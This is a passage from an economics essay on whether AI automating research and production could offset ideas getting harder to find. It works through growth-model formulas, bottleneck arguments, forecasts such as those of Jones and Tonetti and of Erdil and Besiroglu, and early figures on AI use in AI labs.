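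The table shows what these values would mean if technology growth starts at 1.4 percent, with β set to 1/γ and λ at 1.

| γ | Long-run growth if research grows 1% a year | Growth after 100 years of constant research | Ceiling on technology if research shrinks 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 0.27% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 0.47% | 3.1 |
| 0.89 | 0.9% | 0.54% | 3.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.3% | 0.67% | 4.5 |

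If research grows by 1 percent a year, growth stays above 1 percent with γ at 1.3 but ends up slightly below it with γ at 0.89. If research stays constant, a higher γ only delays stagnation. Growth falls below 1 percent after about 25 years with γ at 0.89 and 37 years with γ at 1.3, compared with 10 years at 1/3.

Jones suspects the regional estimates are too high for this purpose. A region that gains people may also draw firms and workers from its neighbours, so part of its gain is another region's loss and cancels out for the country as a whole.

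A high γ also conflicts with the measured growth of research. Ideas contribute 1.0 points of growth a year, which includes the effects of both population growth and the rising share of workers in research. With γ at 0.89, population growth of 1 percent accounts for 0.9 points, leaving only 0.1 for the rising share. With γ at 1.3, population growth alone would account for 1.3 points, so the share of workers in research would have to have fallen since the 1950s.

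Official figures show a large rise in research, but they may overstate it. If many people in 1950 improved products on the factory floor without being counted as researchers, and firms later moved the same work into laboratories, measured research would have grown much faster than actual research. Jones accepts that research intensity, correctly measured, may not have risen. In that case, less of past growth came from temporary sources than his accounting implies, and more of it should last while the population grows. The evidence that research rose a lot is stronger than the evidence that the rise is only a change in who was counted, so a γ nearer to 1/3 remains the better guess, but the difference is too small to rule out the milder forecasts.

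### Untapped talent

The share of people working in research is also still far from the limit in Jones's accounting. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full time in research, or between one and two in every thousand. If that share rose by 2 percent a year, the rate Jones infers for the United States, it would take about a century to reach 1 percent.

Many of the people who could do research never get the chance. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. Jones thinks the number of researchers could grow three- to sevenfold as the rest of the world develops. If γ is 1/3, that increase would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of the gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

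Women are another large source of potential inventors. They made up less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers women face could raise growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Children from poor families and some racial groups are less likely to become inventors than other children with the same mathematics scores, partly because they rarely meet inventors.

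Adding the highest of these figures to the 0.3 points from population gives about 1 percent a year, roughly the threshold for stagnation. This sum is optimistic because the estimates overlap, since many of the missing researchers in China and India are women, and because the 0.3 points depend on the population continuing to grow by 1 percent a year. China's pool of potential researchers should also shrink, as the UN projects that the country's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

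With β at 3, sustaining technology growth of 1 percent a year for a century would take about 20 times as many researchers as today, or some 200 million people. That is only 2 percent of a world population of 10 billion, but it is less certain that enough people would be good at research, given the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate for the earlier US expansion. The researchers would also have to be paid, and each new one would add less to growth than the one before.

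## What the theory predicts if machines do the research

For most of history, better technology produced more food and other goods, so more people survived, and some of them had new ideas that improved technology further. Davidson describes this as a feedback loop. It would explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of very long-run growth found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population, as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

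The loop broke at the frontier around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output still paid for more machines and more research, but it no longer led to more people. Machines and technology could not keep growth accelerating on their own, because a new machine adds less when there is no new worker to run it. Growth settled at a rate where the rising number of researchers roughly offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

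AI could restore the loop if AI systems can do the work of people. More ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find this account of history persuasive. But they give some weight to rival explanations, such as better institutions, and if those are right, a larger workforce would matter less. How much growth would rise also depends on which work machines take over.

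### Machines that only do research

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed the automation of research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In the simple version that Jones uses in his 2021 review, research consists of many tasks. Machines do a share α (alpha) of them and people do the rest, while people still produce all other goods. With λ at 1, the idea production function becomes:

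growth of A = machines^α × researchers^(1−α) × A^(−β)

In the long run, the number of machines grows as fast as output, which grows at the rate of technology, g, plus the rate of population, n. The number of researchers grows at n. Research effort therefore grows at αg + n, and steady growth requires this to equal βg, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Solving for g gives:

g = n / (β − α)

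The table shows long-run technology growth when the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| One third | 0.38% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Half | 0.40% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Two thirds | 0.43% | 3.0% | Rises without limit |
| All | 0.50% | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |

With β at 3, even full automation of research raises growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. A 1 percent gain in technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. Because ideas get harder to find, those machines raise technology by only another third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and the rounds add up to 1.5 percent. The loop cannot sustain itself because each round is smaller than the last. With β at 2/3, each round is at least as big as the last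 once machines do two thirds of research, so the loop can sustain itself.

Automated research would not prevent the Empty Planet either if people still had to produce everything else. Suppose again that technology growth starts at 1.4 percent and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. With β at 3, full automation of research raises the ceiling on technology from 2.1 to only 2.6 times today's level.

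The formula leaves out a possible jump in research effort when machines take over. If they raised effort a hundredfold, technology would eventually be ten times as advanced as it would have been without the jump. Economists would still call this a level effect, but it would be far larger than any other in the growth record.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, also doubt that using AI only in research would make growth explode. They built three models, in which AI makes researchers more productive, adds to their effective number, or helps them build on earlier discoveries. In simulations based on US data, growth exploded only for narrow and probably unlikely combinations of parameter values. They left out AI that can match people in general, which they regard as science fiction, so their results have little bearing on an economy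 where machines also produce the goods.

### A century of better research tools

Jones points out a problem with his own formula. Scientists have automated parts of research for at least a hundred years, with microscopes, lasers, computers, DNA sequencing machines and the internet. The formula implies that this automation should have raised growth. US growth did not rise, although it might have slowed without these tools.

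How much this counts against the formula depends on β. If β were 2/3, automating half of all research tasks would have quadrupled long-run growth, which economists would almost certainly have noticed. If β is 3, the same change adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to see in the data. The record is therefore good evidence against the formula with a low β for the whole economy, but it provides little evidence about the formula at the value that Bloom and colleagues estimate.

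This also bears on two studies, cited by Almeida and colleagues, that report a very low β. Ang and Madsen (2015) used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, and their result corresponds to a β of about 0.02. Klüppel and Knott (2023) found values slightly below zero, which would mean that ideas are getting easier to find. With β at 0.02, growth should have exploded once machines did 2 percent of research, a point that laboratories surely passed long ago. To explain the fall in research productivity, Ang and Madsen argue that a growing variety of products absorbed the extra research, and Klüppel and Knott suggest that firms have become worse at managing research.

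### Machines that do everything

The result is very different if machines also produce all the goods, including more machines. Suppose a fixed share of output goes into building machines. If technology doubles, each machine helps build new ones twice as fast, so the growth rate of the machine stock doubles.

If machines do the research, research effort grows with the number of machines and never levels off, so technology keeps improving. Each improvement also makes the machines multiply faster, which makes research effort grow faster. The growth rate of technology therefore rises without limit for any value of β, though more slowly when β is high.

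If λ is 1 and machines do not wear out, output on the model's steadily accelerating path becomes infinite after (1 + β)/g years, where g is the initial annual growth rate of the machine stock. If g is 10 percent, that takes 12 years with β at 0.2, the value for chips, and 40 years with β at 3. With β at 7, roughly the highest value that Bloom and colleagues found for any crop, it takes 80 years. In each example the growth rate doubles halfway through this period, then doubles again halfway through the time that remains.

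Nobody expects infinite output, and Jones notes that this result assumes an endless supply of ever better ideas. If there is a best possible technology, machines eventually reach it. Growth then stops accelerating but continues at a constant percentage rate, because machines keep building more machines. For example, if technology could at most triple from its current level, a machine stock that now grows by 10 percent a year would end up growing by 30 percent a year.

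Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could be explosive even if technology stopped improving altogether. In their calculation, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

cost of a digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and a digital worker is an AI system that does as much work as an average US worker. The calculation assumes that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time, so saving 20 percent of output, as many countries do, would be enough. The weak point is the assumption that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. But the calculation shows that growth above 30 percent does not have to come from new ideas, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find cannot rule out such growth.

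### How much automation would be enough

In practice, machines are likely to do part of the work in both research and production. Let b be the share of production work that machines do, which in the simple model is also the share of income that goes to their owners. Suppose that technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises, some of it goes into more machines, and these raise output again, until the total rise is 1/(1 − b) percent. The extra machines raise research effort by α/(1 − b) percent, and technology by λ/β times that. If this second improvement in technology is larger than the first, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. The condition is:

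b + α × λ/β > 1

The table shows what this means if machines do the same share of tasks in research and production, with λ at 1.

| β | Share of all tasks above which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 88% |

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition for an economy in which machines do all the research. They use the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to put λ/β at 0.32, so b has to be above 0.68. Growth could then explode even if almost a third of output depended on things that investment cannot multiply, such as land. They conclude that it takes unusual assumptions to avoid explosive growth once AI can replace workers in general, and they put the chance that this century brings both such AI and explosive growth at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure, because they reached it by applying growth models to conditions that nobody has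 observed.

Automating many tasks evidently does not guarantee a higher b. Capital now receives about 30 percent of US income, which puts b at roughly 0.3. According to Jones, this share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even as assembly lines, forklifts and computers took over one task after another.

Economists have two main explanations. In a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, people invent new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors argue that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with ε below one. As machines make some goods cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the work people still do, and this work limits growth. On either account, AI would have to break a long-standing pattern to push b from 0.3 to 0.68. It might if it can learn new tasks as quickly as people invent them, which no earlier machine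 could do.

### Software that improves itself

AI companies could also speed up research without waiting for more machines, by using AI to make AI software more efficient. If a new version needs half as much computing power for the same work, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Ord sets out the mathematics, drawing on a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI does research as well as people do. Here A is the efficiency of the software, and research effort is the number of chips multiplied by A. If the number of chips is fixed, the idea production function becomes:

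growth of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth in efficiency therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if doubling research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. The β here is for AI software, so the estimate of 3, which is for the whole economy, does not apply.

Small differences between λ and β have large effects. The table covers 17 doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of about 130,000-fold, with the first doubling assumed to take six months.

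| | λ is 0.25 above β | λ equals β | λ is 0.25 below β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| All 17 doublings | 3 years | 8.5 years | 48 years |

An improvement of that size may be possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. They expect the ultimate limit on efficiency to be well beyond the brain's.

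A feedback loop in research doesn't necessarily last. The first successful office photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959, saved time for researchers, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier. But it saved so little time that the loop died out almost at once. AI could do a far larger share of the work of improving AI, so whether its loop lasts depends on λ and β.

Studies of several kinds of software suggest that doubling research effort usually more than doubles efficiency. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that software progress would accelerate by itself. *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey, warned that the data behind such estimates are thin, and the table shows that a small change in the estimates would change the outcome. Improving AI also requires computing power for experiments, which the simple formula leaves out.

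λ may be higher for AI because developers can copy their best system. Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of human researchers fell as research expanded. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that copies would not decline in ability, so doubling the number of AI researchers might add more than doubling the number of human researchers would. The formula is also too cautious because, as Ord notes, it counts only cheaper AI labour and leaves out the chance that AI also becomes more intelligent.

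Chips seem even better suited to a feedback loop, because their β is only 0.2. Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling chip speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, speed would be infinite. In reality, each new generation of chips takes time to manufacture, no matter how quickly AI designs it.

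Ord argues that this kind of delay matters for every such loop. The formulas above treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because each new version takes time to design and train. He calls the length of a step the generation time. A finite number of steps can add only a finite amount, so efficiency can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Halving it at every step would be enough, but if it fell in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would still grow without limit.

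He thinks generation times will probably stop falling at some minimum, which rules out infinitely fast progress but not extremely fast progress. Suppose that each version's level is the previous version's level plus its square, and that every step takes six months. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million after two and a half years. The difference between this and an infinite rate would hardly matter to anyone living through it.

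### What AI would have to supply

Self-improving software can raise income only indirectly, by supplying research effort to the rest of the economy, where β is about 3. If λ is 1, research effort would have to grow by 42 percent a year (3 times 14) for technology to grow by 14 percent a year, ten times the 1.4 percent used above. Human research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year.

Technology growth would take time to catch up with the faster growth of research. If research effort grew 42 percent a year, continuously compounded, the first ten years would produce about as much progress as 48 years at the old pace. Research effort would have to double every year, rising about 1,000-fold over the decade, to produce a century of progress in that time.

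MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar answer with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In their first scenario, research effort jumps 21.5-fold, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year to maintain that pace, for a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. Without the initial jump, effort has to grow by around 100 percent a year.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the research capacity of AI is growing at least 25-fold a year, because models are becoming ten times as efficient each year and the hardware to run them is growing 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research while AI's contribution is small. If AI supplies 1 percent as much research as people do, doubling it adds only about 1 percent to the total. Once AI matches human researchers, the total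 grows almost as fast as AI's part of it. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the next decade, or about ten-million-fold, which its model converts into more than 300 years' worth of progress.

That figure depends on λ staying constant at levels of research effort far beyond any that economists have measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula in which returns fall off faster as more researchers work at once, because some steps have to wait for others. It gives the same λ of 0.75 at today's level of effort. If ideas did not get harder to find, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would multiply the growth rate by about 180,000 with a constant λ of 0.75, but by only 13 with this formula. Under the second formula, they no longer find it clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade. They still expect it, partly because AI could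 choose experiments better and reuse existing data. A large acceleration seems likely if AI can replace researchers in most fields, but its size is much less certain than a count of AI researchers suggests.

### Falling research productivity as an objection

Some sceptics argue that falling research productivity makes an AI takeoff unlikely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, present this as a serious problem for people who expect AI to transform society. They cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity has halved repeatedly, whereas believers in a takeoff would expect productivity to double. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, technological progress from AI may soon slow.

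But in a takeoff, research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) would fall much faster than it does now, because it normally falls when research effort grows quickly. If technology grew by 14 percent a year with β at 3, research effort would grow by 42 percent a year and research productivity would halve about every 20 months.

Falling research productivity is a stronger argument against a takeoff if machines take over research but little else. With β at 3, the need for human labour would still limit the supply of machines, and long-run growth would rise only to 0.5 percent. If machines can also produce most goods, including more machines, the same β would delay explosive growth but not prevent it. A sceptic would therefore also need to show that people will remain essential to much of the work outside research.

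## How far bottlenecks slow an AI-driven acceleration

Even if AI does most work at almost no cost, output will depend on the work it cannot do, or does slowly. Economists call an essential task that is hard to improve a weak link, because it limits total output however much other tasks improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applied this idea to AI in 2019 and found that weak links can prevent explosive growth even when machines take over producing ideas. How much weak links matter depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When ε is below one, plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

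### When one task becomes free

Suppose that a law firm produces contracts by drafting and negotiating, that each task accounts for half its costs, and that ε is 1/2. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 / (1/drafting + 1/negotiation)

The table shows what happens when AI makes drafting cheaper and the amount of negotiation stays at 1.

| Amount of drafting | Output | Share of spending on drafting |
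|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The first tenfold increase in drafting raises output by 82 percent, and all further increases combined add only another 10 percent. As drafting gets cheaper, the firm spends less of its budget on it, so further improvements raise output less.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, derive a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

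(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

| What becomes free | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of the economy | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones uses the software case to explain weak links to general audiences. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so with ε at 1/2, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. In a larger example from his article "A.I. and Our Economic Future", AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs. GDP then rises by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. The formula gives that figure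 when ε is 0.2.

These examples probably understate what AI could do. The 2 percent is what people now pay for software, but an AI system that drafts contracts or reads scans takes over work that the statistics count as law or medicine. In the formula, displaced workers also stay idle. If half the law firm's staff had been drafting and those drafters could all learn to negotiate, the firm would do twice as much negotiation, and output would rise to 4 instead of 2.

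The evidence on ε is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits for ε, because some of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. Spending on computers also suggests a low value. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

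### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti circulated drafts in January and March 2026, both marked as preliminary, and published the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. The first half measures how much automation has contributed to US growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and firms hand a task to machines as soon as that becomes cheaper. The handover itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment both methods cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people:

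TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. In the March draft, TFP in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, capital received 35 percent of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second term, capital's share of income times the machines' lead, therefore accounts for essentially all the growth (0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3), and the first term is slightly negative, at −0.1.

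To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over human tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

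The calculation also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks previously used, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at what people do without effort, such as walking. People are slow at the hard tasks, so firms spend a lot of labour on them and gain most from automating them.

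Automating a labour-intensive task frees many workers for the remaining ones, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. With ε at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. That is slightly more than the measured growth in labour's productivity, so the first term is negative. If firms in fact automated tasks that used little labour, the effect would be smaller and people's own improvement would explain more of past growth.

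They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened, because machines would have become ever better at tasks that cost less and less. Their earlier estimate of automation's contribution to past growth was lower, at around half, according to a summary of a February webinar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

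The estimates are very sensitive to the chatbot's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot reported, the lower limit on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, so the data no longer show a large difference. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and planned to repeat the queries many times. That would show whether the answers are consistent, but it wouldn't reveal a bias they all share. Checking a sample of tasks against old factory and farm records would be a better test.

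### Two simulations

The second half of the paper projects future growth. In the model, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, so automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas make machines more productive, which leads firms to automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti take their values for the idea production function from Bloom and colleagues, which correspond to a β of 3 and a λ of 1, and assume 1 percent annual population growth.

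One simulation continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the March figures.

| | Historical pattern | Whole economy like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Just under 10% by 2040 |
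| Outcome if machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Outcome if 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

Under the historical pattern, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people get better at those tasks. This would count as stagnation, though at a much higher income than today's. The paths with and without such tasks look the same for about 75 years, so economists couldn't use growth statistics to tell early on which path the economy was following.

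The slow path is not slow forever. In a middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the long-run formula is:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ (phi) measures the overall strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 for the historical pattern, which implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year. The economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate, because feedback this close to 1 builds up slowly. The long-run rate is also very uncertain. With Φ at 0.8, it would be 4 percent. If the chatbot overstated past automation by a factor of two and nothing else in the calibration changed, their approximate formula would put Φ at about 0.57, and growth would settle at little more than 1 percent.

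In the computing scenario, Φ is about 2, so growth explodes, but weak links still delay the explosion by about 40 years. Even if this pattern is right, the scenario's dates are probably too early, because its growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

The projections changed between versions, but the changes were small compared with the gap between the two scenarios. Under the historical pattern, projected income by 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft, 13 percent in the March version and about 15 percent in slides that Jones presented in May. In the computing scenario, projected growth by 2040 was just under 10 percent in the March version and 13 percent in the May slides.

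Jones and Tonetti regard the scenarios as extremes and expect an outcome between them. In his article, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links, but that this would take decades. He finished the article before he took leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic, starting at the end of June 2026.

### Why other models reach fast growth sooner

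In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, released GATE, which combines a model of AI development with a model of economic growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Epoch's work among studies in which explosive growth is possible. GATE also treats tasks as complements, with ε below one, so weak links alone cannot explain the difference.

The models differ more in what determines the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti infer it from seventy years of data on machines that each did a narrow range of work. If the historical rate continued, people would do about 8 percent of tasks fifty years from now, down from 19 percent in 2023. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on its computing power and the quality of its algorithms. Both have improved so fast that AI could take over many tasks within a few years.

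Growth also depends on investment, which Jones and Tonetti hold at 20 percent of output but which rises in GATE when AI is expected to bring high returns. Explosive growth doesn't require extra investment, though. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation produces it with the same 20 percent, assuming that AI can do everything an average worker does. Much of the gap between 2.5 percent and more than 30 percent growth therefore comes from the assumption about how soon AI can do the last human tasks.

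### The next ten to fifteen years

Economists also disagree about the effect of AI over a single decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year.

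The tenfold gap shows how little we can conclude from this method, because its results are only as reliable as the guesses about tasks and savings. The method is also better suited to estimating cost savings on existing work than the effects of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. Even the higher estimate is smaller than the boost from computers around 2000.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, and argue that five conditions would all have to hold in practice:

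- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to human services or goods that depend on scarce materials.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output and find buyers for it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

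The second condition is another form of the weak-link argument, since spending shifts away from whatever becomes cheap. The fifth condition is less clearly necessary, because the digital workers Erdil and Besiroglu describe could make growth explosive without better technology.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking first about how much richer people will be, then working out the growth rate this implies. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6 percent. The same arithmetic, applied to the table of free tasks, shows that growth depends heavily on ε. If AI made 95 percent of the economy free over 15 years, this alone would raise income by about 5 percent a year with ε at 0.2, but 22 percent with ε at 0.5, even if no displaced worker found other work.

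They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a good test of the most extreme predictions but a poor test of their own baseline, because they would still win if growth reached 12 percent.

### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research may have bottlenecks of its own. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company cannot copy chips as it copies software. Jones cites Epoch AI estimates that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows about tenfold a year, with a factor of 4 from more and better chips and a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms. A feedback loop in software alone would have to run without the gains from chips.

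The formula for free tasks also applies to AI research. If computing for experiments makes up half the cost of research, and AI makes researchers free and unlimited, research would run about 1.2 times as fast when ε is 0.2, twice as fast when ε is 0.5 and eight times as fast when ε is 0.75. If ε is 1 or above, a shortage of computing would not limit how fast research could run.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this ε in 2025 from data on four AI companies. In their main version, researchers and computing power could easily substitute for each other. When they accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, the two became complements, so more researchers could not make up for a lack of computing power.

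The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips, so better software eases the bottleneck. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, and those keep growing, the gains go into bigger experiments rather than more experiments. If AI chooses experiments better than people do, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, scarce computing power would go further but would still limit progress.

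Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity everywhere. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that such a model cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Adding this feedback loop would probably make machines better at cognitive work sooner. It would help less with tasks that depend on robots, buildings or energy, unless the AI also made those much cheaper to produce.

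### If AI can do every task

The main objection to weak-link models is that they treat AI as one more narrow machine. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that ε stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. It forecasts robots as capable as a typical human worker by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn almost any task.

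Jones and Tonetti agree with part of this, since growth also explodes in their model once machines do everything. The main disagreement is about when that will happen. They list work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. AI's rapid progress at computer work makes that forecast more plausible than it once was, but two of the three examples also require a reliable robot. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

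Even without the human links, ε would still matter. Bayesian Investor expects other limits after 2030, such as energy, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. If ε is low, any input that grows slowly can become the weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth could explode even if almost a third of output depended on such inputs, but they assume that these inputs' share of income stays constant. With ε below one, that share would rise as everything else became cheap. The remaining limit could still be far looser than today's, since people can expand energy supply much faster than the population grows.

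Coey doubts that values estimated from past data will still apply. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, or help them direct their effort better, which would raise λ. High returns would also attract innovation to the bottlenecks, whereas in the model each new idea helps every task in a fixed pattern. But firms had that incentive in the past too, so the historical rate of automation already includes their efforts to remove bottlenecks. AI changes the outcome only if it makes those efforts much more successful.

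The same reply is weaker for the elasticity ε, which describes how an economy combines its tasks and so need not change when AI does them instead of people. But past estimates come from firms that organised their work around people. Firms designed around AI might leave out some tasks that now seem essential, and nobody has data yet on an economy of such firms.

Income shares may be an earlier sign than growth rates of how far bottlenecks will slow the acceleration. In the March simulations, capital's share of income stays near 37 percent if the human share of tasks shrinks without reaching zero, and rises to 100 percent if machines take over every task. A fast and lasting rise in capital's share, together with faster growth, would be evidence that the tasks left to humans were disappearing.

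## What AI has done to research and productivity so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research at the companies that build them and had proved several famous theorems, and US output per hour was growing faster than in the 2010s. It is less clear whether AI has begun to offset falling research productivity. It could do so by adding to research effort, so that growth holds up while ideas keep getting harder to find, or by making each dollar of research achieve more.

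Bloom and colleagues base their measure of research effort on spending, so money spent on AI counts as effort just as salaries do. If a laboratory doubles its budget to pay for AI and its technology then improves twice as fast, its research productivity has not changed. Heavy use of AI is therefore evidence of how much goes into research, but not, by itself, of what the research achieves.

### How much research AI does

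The most detailed figures come from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. In October the figure was $2,400, according to a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It had doubled twice in about two months, which is close to the rate Emberson found in the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

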